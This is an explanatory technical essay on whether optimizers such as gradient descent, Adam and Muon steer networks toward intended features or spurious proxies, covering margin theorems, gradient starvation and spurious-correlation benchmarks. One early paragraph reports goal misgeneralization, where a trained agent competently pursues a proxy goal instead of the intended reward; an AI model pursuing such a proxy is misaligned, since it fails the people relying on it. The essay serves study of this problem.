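# Do optimizers' implicit biases affect whether models learn intended goals or proxies?

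## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs on training examples come closer to the right answers. The training loss measures how far off the outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would change if each weight changed, and the optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to update the weights. Large networks have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Some of these settings compute what the designer intended, while others rely on something that was merely correlated with it in the data. Engineers mostly choose an optimizer for speed and stability, and the question is whether their choice also affects which kind of solution training reaches.

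### One training set, two ways to fit it

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built a small example of this problem. They added one fully bright pixel to every training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at a location reserved for that image's digit. In these images, the digit's shape and the pixel's position each determine the label.

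Now imagine two networks that both fit this set completely. One reads the handwriting and the other looks up the pixel. The training loss averages a penalty ℓ over the n training images,

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ; w) is the output of a network with weights w on image xᵢ, and yᵢ is the label. If the two networks give the same output on every training image, they have the same loss, and so does any network that uses a bit of both features to reach those outputs. Fresh images from the same source do not help either, because they carry the pixel too.

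The two networks give different outputs only when the pixel doesn't match the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues made images in which each digit carries the pixel of the digit below it (a zero gets the nine's). Given a seven with the six's pixel, the network that reads the handwriting outputs 7 and the one that reads the pixel outputs 6. They scored the answers on these images twice, once counting the digit as correct and once counting the pixel. They also tested on MNIST images without the added pixel and on images made like the training ones.

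In most datasets, though, the proxy fails on a few training examples, so a network that relied only on the proxy would have a higher training loss. A network can still fit these exceptions without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three such datasets until training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst subgroup. On new examples, accuracy in the worst subgroup was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

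### Core features, shortcuts and biases

In the pixel example, the digit is the intended or core feature, and the pixel is the proxy or spurious one. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define these terms formally in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They split each input x into two parts, x = (xᶜ, xˢ). The part xᶜ is core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and in testing, p_train(xᶜ | y) = p_test(xᶜ | y). The part xˢ is spurious if that distribution changes. In the example, people write sevens the same way in training and in testing, but the bright pixel moves. Because the definition compares two sets of conditions, the training set alone can't identify the pixel as spurious.

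*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although nearly everyone would classify these pictures by shape.

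Goal misgeneralization is the corresponding failure in agents that learn from reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say it occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of R under changed conditions because it still acts capably but behaves as if it were maximizing some other reward R′. In their best-known case, a video-game agent trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level later runs to the right and skips the coin. The definition requires the agent to stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues note that competence and goals are hard to separate in ordinary supervised learning. They also argue that the preconditions (a varied training environment and a proxy that correlates with the reward) hold in almost any realistic task. On their account, whether the agent learns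 the proxy then depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm.

"Inductive bias" covers everything that tilts learning toward some solutions, including the architecture. "Implicit bias" is the narrower term for the part that comes from the training algorithm. The training loss of a modern network has numerous global optima, and different training algorithms may end in different ones (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *The Rich and the Simple*). For linear classifiers, exact theorems describe where each optimizer ends up, and they differ in how they measure the margin between the classes.

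Simplicity bias is less clearly defined, and some of the disagreement in this literature comes from that. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use the term for the tendency of standard training procedures such as SGD to find simple models, and they complain that nobody defines "simple" precisely. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Dragutinović and colleagues use the term to mean that the network learns features one by one, strongest first, so that the function it computes grows more complex in stages. These two kinds of simplicity bias may favour different features. For example, a faint pixel at a fixed spot is very simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, but weak in the sense that matters to Dragutinović and colleagues.

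### Learned first, represented, or used

"The network learned the proxy" can mean that it learned the proxy early, that the proxy is represented in its internal activations, or that the proxy determines its output. These are separate claims, and experiments have found most combinations of them.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easier spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature, and that networks keep the spurious feature in their activations even after they have learned the core one well. A feature learned first may therefore lose its influence on the output while remaining in the activations.

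Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give the clearest example of a gap between what a network represents and what it uses, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained an image classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds on pictures whose background always matched the bird. With mismatched backgrounds, it got 38.4% right in its worst group. With the same birds on plain grey, it got 94%, about as good as a network that had never seen a misleading background. The classifier could therefore recognize the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions. It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which presumably helped.

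A network can also fail to represent a useful feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a linear readout could recover colour almost without error, while shape was harder to recover from some layers than it had been before training. When they paired shape with texture, shape was easier to recover. This ranking matches how easily a readout could recover the features from the untrained network, with colour easiest and texture hardest. The training recipe they describe uses Adam, so this kind of suppression is not limited to plain gradient descent.

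### The update rules

Write g for the gradient at the current weights w, and η for the learning rate. Gradient descent (GD) steps in proportion to the gradient:

w ← w − η g

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the same rule with a cheaper g, the average gradient over a random minibatch of b training examples instead of the whole set. Momentum replaces g with a decaying sum of past gradients, so that steps in a consistent direction build up:

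m ← μ m + g

w ← w − η m

Here μ sits somewhat below 1, often at 0.9 or 0.95.

Suppose now that a network has just two weights, one reading a strong feature and the other a weak one, and that the gradient is (1, 0.01). A gradient of this shape arises, up to its sign, when both inputs match the label but one of them is a hundred times larger in scale. With η = 0.1, GD changes the weights by −0.1 and −0.001, a ratio of 100 to 1. SignGD keeps only the sign of each entry:

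w ← w − η sign(g)

SignGD changes both weights by −0.1. This arithmetic doesn't settle which optimizer is safer, because the proxy could be either feature. If the proxy is the strong feature, GD learns it quickly. If it is the weak feature, GD barely learns it at first, while signGD learns it as fast as the strong one.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

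m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero and are too small early on, so at step t Adam uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε is there only to prevent division by zero.

At Adam's first step, m = (1 − β₁) g, and the correction divides by 1 − β₁, so m̂ = g. Similarly, v̂ = g². Ignoring ε, the step is η g / √(g²) = η g / |g| = η sign(g), which is signGD. On the gradient (1, 0.01), the sizes of Adam's first steps in the two coordinates are therefore also in a 1 to 1 ratio. RMSProp, an older, related method, also divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients but lacks the correction. Without momentum, its first step at β₂ = 0.999 would be about 32 times larger than Adam's, since 1/√0.001 ≈ 32.

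After the first step, Adam and signGD can differ. If a weight's gradient keeps its sign and size, m̂/√v̂ stays near 1 or −1 and Adam keeps behaving like signGD. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, m̂ averages out to roughly zero while v̂ stays at 1, so Adam hardly moves the weight. As Vasudeva and colleagues point out, the two rules coincide at every step only when β₁ = β₂ = 0. Some of their theorems concern this memoryless case, and how far those results carry over to Adam at its usual settings is partly a question for experiments.

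Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix W. It accumulates momentum into a matrix B and takes the singular value decomposition B = U S Vᵀ, which writes the matrix as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon then throws the strengths away:

W ← W − η U Vᵀ

Every direction present in the update now has strength one. Computing the decomposition at each step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration. The *Muon* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, describes a version with five rounds, each of which changes a singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 rises to 0.34, then to 0.99, and afterwards varies between about 0.7 and 1.1, so the resulting strengths are only about one. Spectral descent, the version that theorists analyze,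 uses the exact decomposition and no momentum.

Muon and signGD can take different steps on the same gradient matrix. They agree on a diagonal gradient with entries 1 and 0.01, but not on a 2 × 2 gradient with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The second gradient has strength 1.5 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Spectral descent, which Muon approximates, moves equally along both. SignGD turns all four entries into 1, so its step lies entirely along (1, 1). SignGD evens out the updates to individual weights, which evens out features only where features line up with weights.

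Muon updates only the weight matrices of hidden layers. A standard optimizer, usually AdamW, updates the biases and embeddings, so a "Muon-trained" language model is partly trained with AdamW. AdamW is Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models since pretrained with Muon instead.

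### Test sets and measures

Much of the later evidence comes from five datasets. Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. They also defined the groups that people use for CelebA (celebrity faces) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences).

| Dataset | What the label depends on | Proxy | Size | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | 4,795 training images | 56 waterbirds on land |
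| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 training images | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | whether the first sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open the second | the words "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing" | 206,175 training pairs | 1,521 entailments with negation |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 450,000 comments in all | 16 overlapping groups |
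| Dominoes (MNIST-CIFAR) | car or truck in the bottom half | digit 0 or 1 in the top half | 50,000 training images | set by the experimenter |

The proxies differ between datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In CelebA, by the counts in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so knowing that someone is a man almost always gives the right label, while knowing that someone is a woman is much less informative. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that contains CivilComments, scores models separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (among them male, Muslim and Black), which gives the sixteen groups.

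Dominoes images stack an easy picture on a hard one. In the original version by Shah and colleagues, a handwritten 0 always sits above an automobile and a 1 above a truck, so either half predicts the label. The vehicles come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues made versions in which the digit matches the label in 99% or 95% of images and the vehicle always does, and Vasudeva and colleagues use the 95% version. When the digit also matches every time, the halves never disagree in training, so the data give no reason to favour the vehicle.

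Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst, usually one where proxy and label disagree. A model that followed the proxy alone would score near 0% there, well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists results near the upper end for group DRO, which uses group labels during training to minimize the loss of the worst group: 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. The measure is noisy where groups are small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so one more error among them lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the length of training. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 60.0% when run to convergence and 6.7% when stopped early. A researcher who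 compares two optimizers stopped at different stages could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the optimizer.

Core-only accuracy is accuracy measured with the proxy blanked out, for instance by painting the top half of a Dominoes image black. Black is not quite neutral, though. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty top half as a 1.

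Decoded accuracy, or accuracy after last-layer retraining, is a network's accuracy after its final layer is refitted, with all other layers frozen, on a small dataset in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. It helps show what the network represents, regardless of which features its original output depended on. On Dominoes images whose bottom half was a second digit or a piece of clothing, networks trained on data where the proxy always matched the label had 0% worst-group accuracy before retraining and high worst-group accuracy afterwards. Some of the information recovered this way may have been present before the network was trained. Hermann and Lampinen could decode both shape and texture from an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing, so decoded accuracy is most informative when compared with that of an untrained network.

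### The competing views

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the reliance on proxies to SGD's simplicity bias. Vasudeva and colleagues find Adam more resistant to this bias, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) makes a similar claim for Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues reply that removing the simplicity bias can make a network rely more on a proxy, depending on how strong the proxy is in the data. Barsbey and colleagues report that large learning rates protect against reliance on proxies under several optimizers.

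## Which solution each update rule prefers among those that fit

The claims about Adam and Muon rest partly on the theorems about linear classifiers. In these theorems, the preferred solution differs between optimizers, but whether the difference helps or hurts depends on the proxy.

### Margins

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results, w · x = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. It predicts class +1 if this sum is positive and class −1 if it is negative, so it gets an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) right when the score yᵢ(w · xᵢ) is positive. Data are linearly separable if some w gets every training example right. When the data are separable and inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many directions of w get every training example right, but only some of them generalize well, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

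Doubling w doubles every score but changes no prediction. To compare two directions fairly, one has to divide by the size of w, and this gives the margin:

γ(w) = minᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ) / ‖w‖

The margin is the score of the training example that the classifier gets right by the least, divided by the size of the weights, so it depends on how one measures that size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(Σⱼ wⱼ²), so every weight adds to it. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest weight. Once one weight has reached a given size, all the others can grow to that size without raising the L∞ norm. Maximizing the L∞ margin therefore favours using every coordinate that helps, even a faint one, while maximizing the L2 margin puts most of the weight on the coordinates with the strongest signal.

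### Where gradient descent and Adam end up

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest L2 margin. The proof assumes linearly separable data, a constant learning rate that is not too large, no weight decay, and a smooth loss that falls toward zero exponentially as the score grows, such as the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) for a score u. The result holds for any starting weights.

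On separable data, no finite w brings the loss to zero, so the weights keep growing. An example with a high score u adds only about e⁻ᵘ to the gradient. As the scores rise, the examples with the lowest ones come to dominate the gradient, and w turns into a combination of those examples. That is the property that identifies the largest L2 margin. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

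where ŵ points in the largest-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved a counterpart for Adam in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, showing that the L∞ margin of Adam's solution converges to the largest possible value. Their theorem covers full-batch Adam (every step uses the whole training set) with the stability constant ε set to zero. It requires separable data, β₁ ≤ β₂ and starting weights at which no entry of the gradient is zero. The learning rate must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Schedules proportional to 1/tᵃ with a between 0 and 1 qualify.

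The proof uses the fact that Adam's steps are close to signGD's late in training, so no weight can move much farther than the sum of the learning rates. The lowest score grows by about γ times that sum, where γ is the largest L∞ margin. The ratio of the lowest score to the largest weight therefore approaches γ.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 random points, each with 50 coordinates and a random label. After a million steps, GD had approached the largest L2 margin and Adam the largest L∞ margin, and neither had approached the other's maximum. They chose this dataset from ten because its largest-margin directions under L2 and L∞ differed most, so the gap would be smaller on a typical dataset.

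### Two examples with a proxy

Neither theorem mentions proxies, but a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two update rules could affect whether a model learns a proxy.

If every training input is x when its label is +1 and −x when its label is −1, every example moves the weights in the same direction. Starting from zero, GD moves along x and signGD along sign(x). With ε = 0, Adam also moves along sign(x), because m and √v both scale with the entries of x and the sizes cancel. These directions match the theorems, since x has the largest L2 margin and sign(x) has the largest L∞ margin.

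In the first example, x has one proxy coordinate of size 4 and nine intended coordinates of size 1. GD's weights are proportional to x, so the proxy contributes 4 × 4 = 16 to the score and the intended coordinates contribute 9. SignGD gives all ten weights the same size, so the proxy contributes only 4 and the intended coordinates still contribute 9. Both classifiers fit the training data. If the proxy's sign flips while the label stays the same, GD's score becomes 9 − 16 = −7, so it misclassifies the example. SignGD's score becomes 9 − 4 = 5, which is still correct.

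The second example has ten proxy coordinates of size 0.2 and one intended coordinate of size 1. Under GD, the proxies together contribute 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the intended coordinate contributes 1. Under signGD, the proxies contribute 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the intended coordinate still contributes 1. When the proxies flip, GD's classifier is still right, but signGD's is wrong.

So neither rule is safe in general. On data of this kind, GD gets the flipped cases right if the intended coordinates have a larger sum of squares than the proxy coordinates, and signGD does if they have a larger sum of absolute values. Squaring gives large coordinates more weight relative to small ones, which favours signGD when the proxy is one strong coordinate and GD when the proxy is many faint ones.

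The outcome for signGD also depends on which coordinates represent the data. In the second example, rotating the coordinates can combine the ten faint proxies into a single coordinate of size √(10 × 0.04) ≈ 0.63. The inputs carry the same information as before, but signGD now gets the flipped case right, with 1 against 0.63. GD's result is still 1 against 0.4. In a deep network, each layer mixes the outputs of the one before, so it is hard to know in advance whether a proxy will occupy one coordinate or many.

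The second example resembles a real theorem. According to *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020), Wilson and colleagues (2017) constructed a linear regression task on which adaptive methods converge to a solution that misclassifies new data almost half the time. This construction shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

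### The dispute over the stability constant

Wang and colleagues' own main theorem seems to contradict the one for Adam above. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. In ReLU networks without bias terms, for example, that power is the depth. They proved that RMSProp and Adam without momentum, like GD, end at a KKT point of the L2 margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but in a nonlinear network it need not have the largest margin.

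The contradiction arises because Wang and colleagues keep ε positive. As the loss goes to zero, so do the gradients, and √v eventually falls far below ε. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, so it behaves like GD with a different learning rate. Zhang and colleagues reply that ε is usually 10⁻⁸, so small that engineers seldom train long enough for this to happen. In their test, Adam with this ε behaved much like Adam without it for the full million steps.

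Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when each description holds. For a small ε, Adam first comes close to the largest L∞ margin. Its updates then start to resemble GD's, but the classifier hardly changes for a very long time. With learning rates proportional to 1/√t, the number of steps until the updates change grows like the square of log(1/ε). The number until the classifier moves a given fraction of the way to the largest L2 margin grows like a power of 1/ε. The classifier changes slowly because the weights have grown to a size of about log(1/ε) by the time the updates change, so turning them takes a lot of movement, and GD-like steps on a tiny loss move them very slowly. With learning rates proportional to 1/t, the second number becomes exponential.

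They also trained a small two-layer network on 100 handwritten threes and sixes, with eight random seeds and a constant learning rate. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the updates resembled GD's after about 3,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps the typical run's L2 margin was still only 30% of the way from signGD's to GD's, and no run had reached halfway. At ε = 10⁻⁴, three of the eight runs had reached halfway. This mostly settles the dispute in favour of Zhang and colleagues for training runs of realistic length, at least in models this simple.

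### Other norms and deeper networks

GD and signGD are both forms of steepest descent, in which each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size. GD measures that size with the L2 norm, signGD with the L∞ norm, and spectral descent with the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2024) extended the margin results for steepest descent from linear models to homogeneous networks. It showed that if the weights settle in a direction, that direction is a KKT point of the margin problem in the optimizer's norm. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) showed that Adam is biased toward the L∞ margin in linear classifiers with more than two classes.

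Gronich and Vardi (2026) later proved, in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, that Muon with momentum and a decaying learning rate tends toward KKT points of a margin problem that measures each layer by its spectral norm. This norm limits the strength of every direction in a layer, whereas the L∞ norm limits the size of each weight. Faint directions can therefore grow until they match the strongest one without increasing the norm, so a natural worry is that Muon will learn a proxy made up of many faint directions. Unlike signGD, Muon would behave the same if one rotated the inputs.

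Spectral descent differs from GD only in layers with several outputs. The classifier in the two worked examples has one output, so its weight matrix has a single row and one singular value, and its spectral norm equals its L2 norm. In those examples, spectral descent would move along x, as GD does.

In a second paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that the solution Adam prefers in a deep network depends on the learning rate schedule. They considered a network of depth L, again with ε = 0 and full batches, and a learning rate that shrinks like 1/tᵃ. If a is above 1 − 1/L, Adam favours the L∞ margin. If a is below 1/2 − 1/L, Adam does not maximize the margin for any fixed norm in deep linear networks (several layers without activation functions). Between these thresholds, they could prove the L∞ preference only by assuming that the gradient settles in a direction with no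 zero entries. For a network of depth 3, the two thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.17. A constant learning rate (a = 0) falls below the lower threshold at any depth above 2.

At slow decay, the loss falls so fast that the latest gradients are negligible next to what remains of the early ones in the running average v. The relative sizes of v's entries then stop changing, and Adam becomes momentum GD with a fixed learning rate for each weight, higher where the early gradients were small. It maximizes an L2 margin in which each weight has its own importance. The early gradients set these importances and depend on the starting weights, so two runs on the same data can end at different classifiers if they start from different weights.

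Gronich and Vardi tested this on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as even or odd. The fastest-decaying learning-rate schedule gave the largest L∞ margin, and the constant or nearly constant schedules gave the smallest. The order was the same with ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸. Arguments that treat Adam as a form of signGD are therefore better supported for linear models than for deep networks with a constant learning rate.

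Batch size can also change which solution Adam prefers. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on some specially constructed datasets, Adam with one example per step converges to the solution with the largest L2 margin, whereas full-batch Adam favours the L∞ margin. Signum, which is signGD with momentum, converges to the solution with the largest L∞ margin at every batch size.

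### Weight decay and the gradient penalty

All these results concern weights that grow without bound. AdamW differs from Adam in its weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so allows them to converge. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Their result too requires β₁ ≤ β₂, along with learning rates that never increase and have an infinite sum.

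In the worked examples, the loss under this constraint is lowest when every weight is at its limit and has the same sign as the corresponding entry of x. AdamW would then end at sign(x)/λ and make the same mistake as signGD on the ten faint proxies. But if a network reaches a minimum of the loss before any weight comes near the limit, the constraint has no effect, and the theorem doesn't determine which minimum AdamW reaches.

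To test the bound, Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer on a text dataset in full batches. The largest weight settled below 1/λ with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and with β₁ = β₂. With the usual β₂ = 0.999, it exceeded 1/λ. They had expected this, because their bound for a finite run requires the learning rate times λ to be much smaller than 1 − β₂. They also doubt that weights reach 1/λ when gradients are very noisy, as with small batches.

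A different line of work drops margins altogether and asks what the size of the steps does along the way. If the steps were infinitely small, GD would follow a smooth downhill path on the loss L(w). With a real learning rate η it stays closer to the downhill path of a slightly different function,

L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖²,

where ∇L(w) is the gradient and the norm is L2. GD therefore behaves as if it paid a small penalty for steep places. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding term for Adam. It involves the one-norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and typically it has the opposite sign, so that it works against reducing the gradient. This happens when β₂ is larger than β₁ and ε is small compared with the gradients, which is the normal situation for most of training. With a large ε, Adam has a penalty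 like GD's.

Cattaneo and colleagues then trained several kinds of image classifiers with full-batch Adam on CIFAR-10. The stronger the effect their formula predicted, the worse the networks did on test images. In a follow-up paper, *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) found that Lion, another optimizer with sign-based steps, lacks the effect that AdamW's averaging produces.

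These results don't require separable data or a particular architecture, and they describe training while it is under way, but their connection to proxies is weaker. A network that relies on a proxy can be in a flat region of the loss just as easily as one that relies on the intended feature. The test images in these experiments also came from the same source as the training images, so a proxy would have worked on them too.

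### Networks stopped before the end

The margin theorems describe a limit that GD approaches extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that on almost every dataset the distance to the largest-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. Halving the distance reached after a thousand steps therefore takes a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so it must become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit. Adam is faster in theory, since with learning rates proportional to 1/√t, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the gap in the margin halves whenever the number of steps grows 16-fold.

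Training often stops long before this point. The networks of Fan and Szepesvári classified all their training images correctly after about five steps, but their margins were still changing tens of thousands of steps later. The theorems don't apply to a language model that learns from ordinary text, because the same words can continue in several ways and no weights bring the loss to zero.

A small change to the worked examples shows how much the stopping time can matter. Suppose the proxy has the wrong sign in 1% of the training examples. The data are still separable, but under either norm the largest-margin classifier now gives the proxy no net influence, because any reliance on it lowers the score of the exceptions. This would be true even with one exception in a million, since the margin depends on which examples are present and not on how many there are of each. So if training continues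 indefinitely, both rules avoid relying on the proxy in both worked examples.

After one step, however, each rule still gets the exceptions wrong in one of the two examples. From zero weights, GD moves along the average training example. In the first example, the exceptions are 1% of the data and lower the strong proxy's value in that average only from 4 to 3.92. The resulting classifier gets them wrong, with 9 for the correct label against about 15.7 for the wrong one. In the second example, signGD's first step still gives the ten faint proxies full weight and gets the exceptions wrong, with 1 for the correct label against 2 for the wrong one. Each rule starts with the weakness it had without exceptions, and loses it only as errors on the exceptions come to dominate the gradient.

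Large networks can also fit the training data by memorizing each exception to the proxy and using the proxy everywhere else, as the networks Sagawa and colleagues trained apparently did.

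## The view that plain gradient descent favours shortcuts

The argument against plain gradient descent is based on the order in which it learns features. If the proxy is stronger or simpler than the intended feature, gradient descent learns the proxy first. Once the network gets most training examples right by using the proxy, little gradient remains for learning anything else. This argument depends on proxies usually being the stronger or simpler features, which Shah and colleagues offered as a hypothesis.

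### Why the strongest feature comes first

The simplest network that shows this has two layers and no activation functions. The first layer multiplies a feature by a weight a and the second multiplies the result by a weight b, so the network's response to the feature is s = ab. Let L be the response that best fits the data. If all features have the same average size, L measures the feature's strength, meaning how closely it correlates with the output it predicts. The squared error is then ½(L − s)² plus a constant.

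With very small steps, GD changes a at the rate b(L − s) and b at the rate a(L − s), since each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. If the two weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and s = a² grows at the rate 2s(L − s). Choosing the unit of time to absorb the factor of 2 gives

ds/dt = s(L − s).

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from a small value s₀, the response reaches half its final size at

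t = ln(L/s₀ − 1) / L.

Suppose the proxy has strength 2, the intended feature has strength 1, and both responses start at 0.001. The response to the proxy reaches half its final size at t = ln(1999)/2 ≈ 3.8, when the response to the intended feature is only about 4% of its final size. The response to the intended feature reaches half its final size at t = ln(999) ≈ 6.9. A smaller starting value widens this gap. If both responses start at one millionth, the two times are about 7.3 and 13.8.

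The second layer causes this delay. In a one-layer network, the response would grow at the rate L − s, and both features would reach the halfway point at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.7. With two layers, a response near zero grows at a rate near zero, and a weak feature takes longer to move away from zero.

Dragutinović and colleagues state the general version of this classical result. From a small start, GD in a two-layer linear network learns the components of the relation between inputs and outputs one at a time, strongest first. Before each one, the network lingers near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, for a time proportional to 1/L. (Muon's idealized version learns them in parallel.)

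In the model described so far, the intended feature always catches up with the proxy. A network stopped at t = 5 would have learned 92% of the proxy and 13% of the intended feature, but by t = 12 it would have learned both almost completely. The intended feature catches up because each feature in the model predicts its own part of the output. But a proxy and an intended feature usually predict the same label, in which case they compete.

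### Gradient starvation

To see how the two features compete, suppose every example with label y (+1 or −1) has a proxy of value 2y and an intended feature of value y. Each feature has its own pair of weights, as before, but the network now adds its two responses, so the score is u = 2s₁ + s₂. The gradients for both features share the factor g(u), which measures how quickly the loss falls as the score rises. For the logistic loss, g(u) = 1/(1 + eᵘ). The response to the proxy grows in proportion to 2s₁g, and the response to the intended feature grows in proportion to s₂g.

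s₁ therefore always grows twice as fast as s₂ in percentage terms. When s₁ has grown 1,000-fold, from 0.001 to 1, s₂ has grown only about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000), to 0.032. The proxy then contributes 2 to the score and the intended feature 0.032, a ratio of about 63 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for GD on a single-layer classifier with the same data. By this point g has fallen from about 0.5 to 0.12, and at a score of 5 it is below 0.01. The ratio keeps rising for as long as training continues, so the intended feature never catches up in this version.

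In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined "gradient starvation" for an effect of this kind, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined it by the strength of features in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under that definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. The proof assumes two classes, the logistic loss with weight decay, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

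They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two crescents of points. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift opened a thin gap between the crescents, and the network learned to tell them apart by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay and dropout didn't restore the curved boundary.

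Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that follows the arrows already has a training loss near zero, so it has almost no gradient from which to learn chess. They see no harm in learning the arrows, only in failing to learn chess as a result. They add that starvation can also help when the strong feature will keep working, because it protects the network from picking up weaker features that won't.

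Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, so that the network gains less from becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The networks still responded to colour, but they had also learned the shapes.

This experiment is weaker evidence about gradient descent than it looks. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, whereas colour predicted 80% or 90%, depending on the part of the training set. Any good fit to those labels would have used the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the training settings with access to the test conditions, as was usual for this dataset.

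### Simple features that crowd out complex ones

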